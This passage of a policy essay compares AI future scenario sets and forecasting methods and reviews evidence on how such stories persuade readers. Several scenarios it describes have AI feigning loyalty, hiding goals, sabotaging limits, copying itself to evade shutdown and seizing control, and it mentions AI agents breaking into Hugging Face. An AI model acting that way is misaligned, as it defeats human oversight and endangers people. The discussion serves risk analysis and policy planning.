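- It dropped worlds with a clear front-runner, a narrow American lead over China and no international agreement, because it thought they could not all be true.
- It dropped worlds in which powerful models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It considered these plausible but less useful to policymakers.
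- It dropped an arms race between the US and China without automated research, which it judged unrealistic.

These rules still leave 210 combinations of answers. Five of the eight joint answers to the questions about automated research, alignment and the arms race survive. Seven of eight survive for the questions about the front-runner, the American lead and the agreement, and three of four for those about open models and misuse. The ninth question, about useful AI agents, can still go either way, which gives 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210. The Centre reduced these to about ten by grouping similar worlds and discussing which ones it had to include, so it removed most of them by editorial judgement rather than because they were impossible.

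Outside experts then changed the result. The Centre's staff had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but some of the 20 experts they consulted expected a long, tense standoff. A writer with one storyline would have had to overrule somebody. The Centre wrote both. These are the pairs of endings in Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*:

| Scenario | First ending | Second ending |
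|---|---|---|
| Plateau | A last, huge training run disappoints, and cheap, modest AI spreads widely | The run succeeds, a rival releases a similar model, and hackers remove its safeguards |
| Big AI | Digital workers bring growth but leave human labour behind | A few companies become too powerful for governments to challenge |
| Diplomacy | Development continues steadily under controls | Competition resumes after an unstable pause |
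| Arms race | China invades Taiwan | China blockades Taiwan, and a nuclear standoff ends in a fragile truce |
| Take-off | AI systems run the economy, mostly for people's benefit | AI systems turn out to have been feigning loyalty and seize control |

The pairs branch on different kinds of questions. The two Arms race endings depend on a decision, what China's president orders, while Plateau depends on whether one more increase in scale works, which nobody can choose.

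### What the sets split on

These projects start with many factors but organise their futures mainly by the pace of progress. The UK office groups its five scenarios by whether progress slows, continues or takes off. Pace is also one of the Centre's two main variables. Hobbs and colleagues use pace alone, with four paths in which progress to 2030 stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. On the first path, AI stays roughly where it was in late 2025. On the third, it can do many month-long professional tasks on a computer, and on the fourth, it matches or outdoes people at most or all kinds of work. Each path has two variants, which also differ in what AI can do. In one variant, for example, AI learns poorly on the job.

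Pace is probably a popular question to branch on because researchers can measure it. Hobbs and colleagues plot their paths by the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. Nobody has a comparable measure of how hard it will be to align a system more capable than any that exists.

A measurable split is useful because events can rule out a branch. The jump in automated research that Anthropic reported for 2026 is hard to reconcile with a plateau at the level of late 2025. The UK office had already dropped the plateau by June, and even its slowest scenario has AI in 2030 that is substantially more capable than today's.

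But pace up to 2030 is different from takeoff speed. AI could improve slowly until 2033, then rapidly within months once it can do research on its own. A set of scenarios that stops at 2030 would group that world with those where nothing dramatic ever happens. The UK office partly deals with this by adding an outlook to 2040. There it warns that a slow decade could leave institutions more surprised by a sudden breakthrough, but the summary of Slow Burn omits this warning.

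The sets also branch more on technology than on how people respond to it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes this criticism of two scenarios in which AI gradually takes power from people. In both, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, although protest movements and political conflict could redirect or reverse the process. The Centre considered a public backlash in which more than 70% of people want to shut down AI progress. It left the backlash out of its nine core questions because it saw it as a cause of other things, such as a treaty.

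### The futures that go missing

In the UK table, both scenarios with steady progress score 4 or 5 for security, while Take-Off, the only one with very fast progress, scores 1. In Take-Off, the leading AI has picked up hidden goals during training, controls critical systems and sabotages work that might limit it. No scenario combines very fast progress with trustworthy AI, or steady progress with untrustworthy AI. Security varies between good and poor only among the scenarios with slow progress.

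The Department of Health and Social Care assumed advanced AI and chose three scenarios from the set to test health policy: Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. This selection makes the problem worse because pace and safety change together across the three scenarios, so an official can't tell which of them caused a policy to fail.

The UK office links the two because, it argues, safety measures tend to lag behind capability and may do so even more when capability improves quickly. Its Take-Off scenario adds an arms race in which both sides neglect safety. The Centre for Future Generations reasons similarly about "discontinuous take-off", which it defines as going from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in less than a month. It treats this as an upstream driver rather than a core question because the main effect would be to make misalignment more likely.

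Both arguments are reasonable, but they show only that fast progress makes trouble with alignment more likely. They don't show that fast progress and easy alignment contradict each other, and only a contradiction justifies excluding the pair. The UK office itself says that existing methods may be adequate, or that AI may absorb human values from its training data. If AI can do alignment research, as Leike hopes, whatever speeds up AI research could speed up safety research too. Because the office declines to estimate how likely its scenarios are, it can't easily defend leaving one out as unlikely.

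The missing future, a fast takeoff with easy alignment, may not be improbable. On the odds given in Halden, its probability is 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%, compared with 16% for a slow takeoff with easy alignment. Even if a fast takeoff raised the chance of hard alignment to 80%, the missing future would still have a 12% chance.

A government facing a loyal and dominant AI would also need different preparations, including laws on who may command it. Those laws would matter much less in Take-Off, where the AI follows nobody's orders. Officials who have only practised for Take-Off may mistake rapid progress for a sign of misalignment, when it shows only how fast AI is improving.

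The 2024 version of the UK set came closer to including this future. Its scenario "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" scored 5 for capability and 4 for safety. In 2026 the Government Office for Science merged it with a more dangerous scenario and cut the safety score to 1, explaining that the lower score better reflected the story's themes. The story already involved misalignment, so the old score had described it poorly. The office corrected the score but didn't write a scenario that fit the original scores.

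A single security score might also give the same middling number to a loyal AI that terrorists can exploit and a disloyal one that they can't reach. The first problem calls for limits on who can use the system, and the second for limits on the system itself.

The Centre's own pruning removes a different future, one with slow progress and misaligned AI, because it drops worlds where alignment is unsolved and AI research isn't automated. The UK office considered that future worth a scenario. In Open Frontier, progress has slowed, but rogue systems still coordinate large numbers of copies, gather resources and evade shutdown. The Centre's exclusion is also hard to defend after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, since AI was doing only part of the companies' research at the time.

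But the Centre handles fast progress better than the UK office does. Take-off tells one story until early 2030, by which time AI systems run whole organisations and their developers have put off the deeper work on alignment. In one ending the systems prove broadly benign, though some have developed interests of their own. In the other they have been waiting for a chance to strike, and they do so in 2032. The endings differ on a fact about the systems' aims, and nobody in the story can tell which branch they are on until that strike, so a government in that position would have to prepare for both.

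The same design would fix the UK set with little extra work. Take-Off could keep its account of very fast progress and add a second ending in which the leading AI does what its operators ask. The choice is harder when a set has room for only five stories, because each one added to cover alignment replaces one about jobs, trade or open models. Officials who would have to draft a halt order need the alignment branch, but a department that cares mainly about hospital staffing could sensibly leave it out.

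## The case for combining detailed stories with forecasts

An author can write several branches in detail, estimate how likely each branch is, and describe what evidence would show which one the world is on. Halden's author did a little of this when she gave a 60% chance of losing control after a tenfold speed-up and 15% after a doubling. Forecasters have developed more systematic methods, and since 2023 they have tried them on AI.

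### Stories supply the questions

The best-known proposal for combining scenarios with forecasts comes from national security. Scoblic and Tetlock argue in *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020) that scenarios tend to be too broad to guide a decision and forecasts too narrow. A RAND report, for example, described four versions of China in 2050, from "triumphant" to "imploding". An official who must allow for all of them can hardly choose a strategy. A forecaster can estimate the chance that a naval skirmish will kill at least two Americans by December, but the official wants to know how far China will threaten American interests over decades. Even the best forecasters do little better than chance on events three to five years away.

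Scoblic and Tetlock propose using scenarios to generate forecasting questions. For each scenario, analysts write a question cluster, a varied set of short-range questions whose answers would help show whether that future is becoming more likely. Their cluster for a future in which China triumphs included whether it would control a disputed island by the end of 2020 and whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023. No single answer is conclusive, but if the forecasts in a cluster all start to move the same way, officials can rethink their strategy before any of the events has happened.

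Each question has to pass the "clairvoyance test", meaning someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. For example, "Will Halden release two models less than a month apart before July 2029?" passes, while "Will Halden's research speed up a lot?" does not.

Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, combined scenarios with forecasts in a 2023 workshop. Their four scenarios for 2030 differed in takeoff speed and in how far companies and countries cooperated. Experts listed and ranked developments that would push the world towards each scenario, and mixed teams of experts and forecasters then answered questions about the most important ones. They put the chance that more than ten organisations would be at the forefront of AI in 2030 at 51% or 68%, depending on policy towards computer hardware. Only five or six people answered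 each question on average, so the workshop is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a source of estimates.

### Scoring a question by what its answer would change

Analysts need a way to choose the questions, because a dramatic event may be weak evidence about the outcome they care about. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American group that includes Tetlock, scores a question by how much its answer would change a forecaster's probability of a later outcome. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, illustrates the method with an imaginary forecaster called Alice.

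Alice gives a 20% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. She gives a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If that happens, she will raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28%. Her estimate if it doesn't happen, *x*, follows from the other numbers, because the two cases must average out to what she believes now:

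0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × *x* = 20%, so *x* = 15.7%

Alice therefore has a 35% chance of moving up by 8 percentage points and a 65% chance of moving down by 4.3. The expected rise and the expected fall cancel out. If they didn't, she would have a reason to change her estimate today. The average size of the move, ignoring its direction, is:

0.35 × 8 + 0.65 × 4.3 = 5.6 points

The institute's own score, the value of information, is a refinement of this. It gives more weight to changes near zero, since a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% often means more than a rise from 15% to 18%. If *c* is the event in question and *U* the catastrophe, the score is:

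P(c) × D[P(U|c), P(U)] + P(not c) × D[P(U|not c), P(U)]

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability differs from another. The result is expressed as a percentage of the score for knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. Alice's question scores 2%, which is typical of the questions that people worried about AI ranked highly.

Halden's author would learn far more from knowing the takeoff speed. She gives a fast takeoff a 60% chance, and puts the risk of losing control at 60% if takeoff is fast and 15% if it is slow, which makes the overall risk 42%. Learning the speed would raise that estimate by 18 points or lower it by 27, a change of about 22 points on average. But nobody can tell her the speed until the takeoff is under way, so she has to rely on signposts. Suppose a gap of less than a month between models has an 80% chance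 of appearing on the fast branch and a 20% chance on the slow one. Seeing whether it appears would change her estimate by 13 points on average, about 40% less than learning the speed itself.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, used the score to find better questions. A conditional tree is a diagram in which each event makes the next one more or less likely. Theirs ended with human extinction from AI by 2100. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, asking each for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change their estimate of the extinction risk. They turned the answers into 75 questions and had eight superforecasters rate them. Among questions that will be settled by 2030, a selection from the interviews was on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on forecasting sites.

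With so few raters, the ranking of individual questions means much less. The top question for 2030 was whether AI systems would be shutting large numbers of people out of things like bank accounts, elections or the internet. It ranked first because of one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened.

Seven of the superforecasters then judged all 16 combinations of four events, including AI accidentally killing more than a million people. Their average estimate of the probability of extinction was 0.94%. It rose more than tenfold if all four events happened and fell by about two-thirds if none did. The result is in effect a set of scenarios with a probability for every branch but no stories. When pruning, the UK office had to keep or discard each combination, whereas a forecaster can keep an unlikely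 one, such as a fast takeoff with easy alignment, and give it a low probability.

### How far the best questions would narrow the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues used similar scores to study why informed people disagree so much about AI risk. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The participants spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for questions whose answers would change their minds by 2030. By the end, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's had fallen from 25% to 20%.

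One of their best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to 21.48 on average, a reduction of about 5%.

This is partly because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot, without contradicting themselves, expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* adds that if one question could settle a large dispute, people would probably disagree less already. The study also didn't cover combinations of surprising events, which might move people more.

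The two groups also learned most from different kinds of questions, the worried group from those about alignment research and the sceptics from those about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. McCaslin and colleagues found a similar split. The question of whether anyone will have built an aligned human-level AI by 2070 scored 14.7% with worried experts and 0.4% with sceptical superforecasters. A set of scenarios that branches only on alignment difficulty may therefore be very useful to the worried group but almost useless to the sceptics.

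Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outdo people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the worried group's median year for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. This disagreement seems partly about takeoff speed. Events before 2030 can't do much to settle it, but they can show whose short-range forecasts were better. For example, the worried group gave METR's finding a 25% chance by 2030, and the sceptics gave it 1%.

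These were small groups, and the study's funder and its contacts had suggested the worried participants. Still, given this result, question clusters can help people who agree on how the future could unfold see which course events are taking, but they probably won't resolve disagreements about how it could unfold.

### What the expert panel has added

In June 2025 the institute began a much larger survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between them and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Even if an author could identify the right expert, that expert's forecast would still leave a wide range of futures to choose from.

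The panel also turned whole scenarios into a forecasting question. No detailed story will come true exactly, so the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked experts what share of the panel would choose each description as closest to reality at the end of 2030. On average, they expected 23% to choose the rapid scenario and 28% the slow one. Even specialists can misinterpret such numbers, as the institute did when it first reported them as probabilities, which it corrected after readers objected (see the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, 2025). The figures don't show how certain a forecaster is, because someone certain that 30% of the panel will choose a scenario gives the same answer as someone who only thinks it likely.

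Later surveys estimated the risk in each branch. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 was slow, and a 10% chance if it was rapid. A government can use that comparison without first deciding how fast it expects progress to be.

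Forecasts can also show how unusual a story is. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists about growth in similar scenarios. According to Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*, the median economist expected annual American growth of 3.5% by 2050 even if AI surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks. In *AI 2040*, growth is 50% in 2032. The forecasts don't prove the story wrong, but they show that it differs from most economists' views on what very capable AI would do, as well as on when it will arrive.

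Conditional forecasts work less well when a scenario branches on a decision. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that people who hear that a government has passed strict AI rules may conclude that AI has become alarming. They might then estimate a higher risk of catastrophe with the rules than without them, even if they think the rules help. Halden's author would have the same problem if she asked how likely a loss of control was after the government halted the work. To learn whether the halt helps, she has to describe the same dangerous system in both branches and change only whether the government orders the halt, which is easier in a detailed story than in a one-line question.

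Short-range forecasts can also date quickly. In spring 2026 the panel's experts forecast the length of software task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. This early result was still useful to anyone tracking the branches, because it suggested within weeks that progress was running ahead of expectations.

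### Many authors, each with one story

Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project proposes a different combination in *Plan A* (2026), published the day after his group's *AI 2040*. He calls for "a large set of competing concrete scenarios", some of them predictions and others recommendations. He argues that most proposals for handling advanced AI are too abstract to judge, because nobody has worked through even one future in which a government adopts them. Each author would commit to one path, and readers would see the branches by comparing the scenarios.

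Larsen's list includes an indefinite halt, regulation that starts domestically, treaties limiting AI chips and a single international project. He also wants variations on his group's plan. Tom Davidson, a critic of that plan, worries that it allows countries to build up a huge stock of computing power, which companies could turn to AI research if the rules collapsed. A variant could limit how much computing power countries build up.

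Most of these forks concern decisions. Larsen describes the task as getting through an intelligence explosion, so an author who follows his list will probably start with a fast takeoff. He also invites people to vary any of the plan's published assumptions, which could produce a story with a slow takeoff or easy alignment. But people who expect AI to develop gradually have less reason to spend a year writing a long scenario.

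Ten stories that answer the disputed questions the same way cover no more of the possible answers than one story does. The scenarios described so far already tend to share answers, since nearly all of those with very fast progress also have misaligned AI.

Recruiting authors from different professions may not help much. In the expert panel's first three surveys, the group forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists differed significantly in only 32 of 408 comparisons. An editor would do better to choose authors by their answers to the cruxes, and to commission a story for any combination of answers that nobody volunteers to write. If every author also forecast the same twenty near-term events, readers could see where the stories diverge and which author was forecasting most accurately.

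### Whether to attach probabilities at all

Some scenario writers refuse to give probabilities. The Government Office for Science declines to estimate how likely its five scenarios are, and climate scientists have long disagreed about whether to assign probabilities to theirs. One reason for refusing is that there is no precedent to base an estimate on. In 2023, one group put the chance of existential catastrophe at 0.12% and another at 20%, and an average would have represented neither.

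Sarma and colleagues argue that planners often don't need to know how likely an event is. They point out that armed forces prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. Officials also learn little from a 20% forecast about whether a particular policy would change the odds. Sarma and colleagues would rather officials prepare for futures that are plausible, serious and difficult, and agree in advance on triggers for changing course. One of their triggers is AI automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic reported 26% on a similar but not identical measure for August 2026.

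Advocates of adding forecasts to scenarios usually argue that readers will supply their own probabilities if the author doesn't. Scoblic and Tetlock note that people often mistake a plausible story for a probable one. For example, people may think a war with China that starts in the Taiwan Strait is more likely than a war with China from any cause, even though the second includes the first. Someone who reads five official scenarios without odds may give each a one-in-five chance, or assume that the government expects the most vivid one. The experts who helped write the scenarios might disagree with both guesses.

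The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because an author can assign probabilities to the forks and signposts without assigning one to each complete story. Scoblic and Tetlock do this with their clusters, and Sarma and colleagues also want forecasts that depend on what governments choose. The UK office could publish forecasts for a few events in 2027 that would help distinguish Take-Off from Slow Burn, without saying how likely either scenario is.

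Some decisions, however, require knowing the overall odds. Drafting a halt order takes so little work that it is worth doing whether the chance of a fast and dangerous takeoff is 5% or 50%. Stopping Halden's work for six months is expensive, so whether it is worth doing depends on that chance, and a minister whose advisers give her no estimate will have to use her own.

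## Does a single storyline persuade more people?

A scenario can persuade by getting people's attention, by changing what they believe or by changing what they do. It often has one of these effects without the others. A minister might read every page of Halden's story and still find it far-fetched, or come to believe it and never draft a halt order. She might also draft the order without believing the story, because her voters are frightened.

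### Stories compared with other messages

Researchers have run many experiments comparing stories with other kinds of message, often in health campaigns. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) pooled 77 comparisons involving film, television and radio, with 24,380 participants. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) pooled 14 studies, some with printed stories, that tested people straight after the message and again up to six months later. An older analysis, *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, covers 25 studies. The table gives the average advantage of stories in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

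| Analysis | What the story competed with | Studies | Advantage of the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahmani and colleagues | No message, or an unrelated one | 63 | 0.24 |
| Rahmani and colleagues | The same content without a story | 14 | 0.23, but could be zero |
| Oschatz and Marker | A message without a story, tested at once | 14 | 0.14 |
| Oschatz and Marker | A message without a story, tested 1–180 days later | 14 | 0.16 |
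| *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* | A message without a story | 25 | 0.13 |

An advantage of 0.14 is small, enough to move a typical reader from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. The gap between the two kinds of message remained after an average of two months, though the effects of both had probably faded by then. Stories also have less effect outside the laboratory, where conditions are closer to those of a busy official. When Rahmani and colleagues compared stories with no message or an unrelated one, the effect was 0.32 in laboratories but 0.11 in everyday settings, where the true effect could be zero.

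AI scenarios are mostly text, and the evidence on whether printed stories persuade people conflicts. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* found no significant effect from printed stories. Oschatz and Marker found a larger advantage for print than for audio and video, but the difference could be due to chance.

Stories seem to be better at changing intentions than beliefs. Oschatz and Marker found that stories had no reliable advantage in changing beliefs, but small advantages in changing attitudes, intentions and behaviour. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* found that statistics did more to change beliefs and attitudes, while stories did more to change intentions. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) found that stories in environmental campaigns raised both people's sense of risk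 and their intention to act. *The persuasive effects of narratives* (Ma and Nan, 2025) covered 30 earlier reviews and found an overall advantage for stories, but mixed results when stories were compared with statistics.

So a good graph may convince readers that takeoff could be fast just as well as a story would. A story is more likely to help if the author wants readers to act. Even that is uncertain for AI, because many of these studies concerned actions people can arrange for themselves, such as cancer screening, whereas no reader alone can halt Halden's work.

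Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main advantage of stories may be that a good one can reach people who would have avoided a lecture. Participants do tend to enjoy stories more. But none of the experiments comparing stories with other messages let people choose whether to watch, so they can't show how large this advantage is.

This evidence doesn't compare one story with several. A scenario set is usually made of stories too, so any advantage stories have over arguments helps both designs. A single storyline could still persuade more if readers become more absorbed in one long plot than in five short ones. But Oschatz and Marker found that absorption explained only about 0.01 of the immediate advantage. Their result, though based on few studies, gives little reason to expect deeper absorption to make a storyline much more persuasive.

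### Experiments on warnings about AI

The experiment closest to the question is a survey of AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Each expert read one of four randomly assigned texts. One was an extract from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future. The others were an argument by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology in general, and a news article that did not discuss extinction.

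Field found a slight shift towards concern but no significant difference between the texts. The experts rated Russell's argument most favourably, and one complained that the text they read offered "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Only 87 of the 111 participants got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the test would almost certainly have missed an advantage of 0.14.

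Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards the readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence on whether they worried more about losing control of AI was inconclusive. One sitting can therefore change some opinions, although the researchers compared these readers only with their own earlier answers. Other participants read neutral articles in two versions, one of which described AI in more human terms. The wording made little difference, so a text's claims may matter more than its style.

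*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group. That could be a problem for Halden's story, which ends with a company losing control of its AI. A scenario set can give jobs their own branch, as the Halden grid does.

But a single storyline can also start with jobs. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that reacted to messages about AI risk. One sequence worked with conservatives and liberals of both sexes. It began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then covered the break-in at Hugging Face, and ended with future catastrophe. Focus groups can identify a promising message, but they can't show that it changes anyone's mind for long.

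Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found that concern about current harms stayed high even after dramatic warnings. They ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the US and the UK, according to DIZH, a Swiss research initiative. Their finding counts against one argument for using a set of scenarios, which is that a single catastrophic story might make people forget nearer dangers.

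A scenario can also make a danger feel closer to people without changing their policy views much. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), participants worked with an AI system to write stories about their own lives under different policies. Compared with a standard vignette, this made the risks feel closer by similar amounts in the two subjects tested (0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations). But the effect on policy attitudes was 0.54 for satellite cybersecurity and only 0.16 for science funding. Neither subject was AI risk, but the gap is a reason not to treat a reader's sense of urgency as support for a policy.

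### The Citrini scenario and the stock market

The most dramatic case in which a single storyline seemed to make people act came from finance. On 22 February 2026 the investment newsletter Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a story written as a market report from June 2028. In it, AI agents have replaced vast numbers of office workers and consumer spending has collapsed. FXStreet's *Citrini’s AI doom report sees software, payment stocks tumble* (2026) reports that, in the story, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is 38% below its peak.

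The next day the Dow Jones index fell by 821.9 points, or 1.7%, according to City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off*. *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) reports that shares in many companies named in the story fell much further. The software firms Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each lost more than 9%. Citrini had called its text a "scenario, not a prediction".

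Commentators disagree about how much of the selling the story caused. TheStreet calls it the primary reason, in a market that was already nervous. The economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, says only that it "may have played a role", since it is always hard to know why markets move on a given day. City AM also mentions uncertainty about trade and pressure from new AI tools. Those tools could explain the falls in software shares even without the Citrini story. The falls at American Express and the delivery company DoorDash are slightly better evidence of the story's effect, because new AI tools threaten such businesses less directly.

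Even if the story caused the selling, the traders may not have believed it. Someone who thinks a scenario is nonsense still has a reason to sell if she expects others to panic. The market reaction is therefore better evidence that people noticed the story and acted on it than that it changed their beliefs.

It is also weak evidence that the single storyline is what persuaded readers. Fortune (2026) describes Citrini as the top finance newsletter on Substack, though FXStreet calls it little known before that Monday. Citrini was also writing about shares for people who could sell them. The timing helped too, because AI fears had already set off several waves of selling over the previous year, according to Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026).

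Earlier in February, the AI executive Matt Shumer had published an essay urging office workers to be afraid. Fortune reports that the essay, which was an argument rather than a scenario, drew 85 million views on X. FXStreet's early count for Citrini's story was 22 million. The counts come from different days, but they give little reason to think a warning needs a plot to spread. A fair test of the single-storyline form would have required Citrini to also publish a set of scenarios to a similar audience in a similar week.

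### Who reads *AI 2027* and the official sets

*AI 2027* attracted nearly a million website visitors, according to Future Scouting's *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast*, a highly critical review. That is a large audience for a long text with footnotes, but the count doesn't show how many visitors finished the story, how many were officials, or whether any official acted differently afterwards.

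Kokotajlo and Alexander also had advantages unrelated to telling a single story. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI and had a record of successful predictions, and Alexander already had a following as a blogger. The same people might have drawn a similar audience with four scenarios.

Readers who seek out a warning may also be worried already. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on surveys taken before and after a talk at Harvard in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median estimate of existential risk after the talk was 70%. People who choose to attend such a talk are unlikely to resemble the public.

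Official sets depend less on fame. The Government Office for Science wrote its first set mainly for government departments and AI policy experts, and prepared it quickly to inform the international AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Civil servants may use such a report because it is part of their job, even if they find it dull. The health department used three scenarios from the later set to test policy, though testing a policy doesn't mean changing it. The OECD also has a ready audience in its member governments, but they too could use its scenarios without changing policy.

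### The comfortable branch and the rejected step

Someone who favours a single storyline can argue that a set of scenarios lets each reader choose the future that gives them the least reason to act. Halden's chief executive will prefer the one in which alignment is easy, and a minister with a crowded timetable will prefer the one in which takeoff is slow. Both can praise the report as balanced without changing what they do.

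The five original British scenarios provide a little evidence against the idea that a single storyline persuades more people. When researchers discussed them with members of the public, participants found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities and agreed that safety mattered more than capability. But the Government Office for Science had left out all the largely benign futures, so participants had few reassuring scenarios to choose from. The exercise was also smaller and quicker than the office would have liked.

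A single storyline offers a different way out, because a sceptic can dismiss all of it by rejecting one step. The AI critic Gary Marcus did something similar with arithmetic. Future Scouting reports that he took eight conditions that *AI 2027* needs and gave each a 5% chance:

0.05^8 ≈ 0.000000004%

He called the result "indistinguishable from zero", but it depends almost entirely on the 5% figure. If each step had an 80% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the whole path would have a 17% chance. The calculation also leaves out every other path to a similar ending, and a set of scenarios would include some of those.

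Not every sceptic rejects the whole story. The NESS's *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026), a post on a sceptics' website, calls the scenario unlikely but finds each of its basic elements plausible. It treats the dispute over dates as minor, since adding 20 years would not make the ending much more comforting. How much of the story a reader rejects probably depends on which step they doubt. Changing the date leaves the plot intact, but Timothy B. Lee's doubts about the power of superintelligence undermine most of it.

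A single story can lose readers who doubt its premises, and a branching set can lose readers who choose a comfortable branch. These losses could easily be equal. Suppose 100 officials receive Halden's story, 40 find its premises believable, and the story moves half of those 40 to request a draft halt order. That makes 20 requests. A branching set might keep 80 officials interested but move only a quarter of them to make the request, also 20, because it offers comfortable branches.

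### An experiment that could settle it

To find the real numbers, researchers could start by commissioning four Halden stories from one team, one for each combination of takeoff speed and alignment difficulty. They would remove the authors' names and randomly give each participant one of these:

- one of the four stories
- all four stories at full length
- all four stories, cut to the total length of one
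- a plain argument that makes the same claims
- an unrelated article

Using each of the four stories in turn as the single storyline would prevent one frightening plot from making that format look more persuasive than it is. Comparing the two versions of the set would separate the effect of branching from the effect of reading more, which matters because Choi and colleagues found that longer messages changed behaviour more.

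The researchers would measure attention by letting some participants choose between their assigned text and other reading. They would measure belief by asking participants for the chances of a fast takeoff, hard alignment and loss of control before the reading, just after it and two months later. Higher estimates would show that the text was persuasive but not that it was accurate, since a vivid story can inflate them. They could measure action by recording who writes to a politician or, among officials, who asks for legal advice on a halt order. They would use participants' earlier views to check whether sceptics give up on the single storyline and whether people offered several branches settle on the one that suits them.

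The main result should be the number of people who act divided by the number offered the text, including those who never open it. If only readers were counted, a scenario that convinces a few enthusiasts could score higher than one that reaches many more people.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.14 standard deviations in belief, the experiment would need about 800 readers per group, or 4,000 in total. A study of the public could easily recruit that many, since Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than 10,000 people. Officials are much harder to recruit. With 100 of them in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, which is larger than any average in the table of story experiments.

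## Does a single storyline anchor its readers, and do branches prevent it?

A minister who reads Halden's story may come away more certain of disaster than its author is, or with 2029 stuck in her mind. Branches would give her other dates and endings to compare. Experiments give some support to the worry about single stories, but much less to the idea that adding more stories solves the problem.

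### Why a detailed story feels likely

People often judge how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine it coming about. *The Simulation Heuristic* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1981) gave this habit its name. Kahneman and Tversky distinguish it from judging by the examples that come to mind, because people recall examples and construct scenarios in different ways and to answer different questions. Nobody can recall a company losing control of a superintelligence, so readers have to construct a scenario, and a detailed storyline supplies one.

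Detail also tempts people into a mistake about probability, which Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called the conjunction fallacy. Two events together can't be more probable than either one alone:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Both lay people and experts often rate a combination of events as more likely than one of those events alone, because the combination fits better with what they picture. The forum post *Conjunction Fallacy* describes a test on professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the US and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance of both that break and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave the higher estimate, although an invasion was only one of several possible causes of a break.

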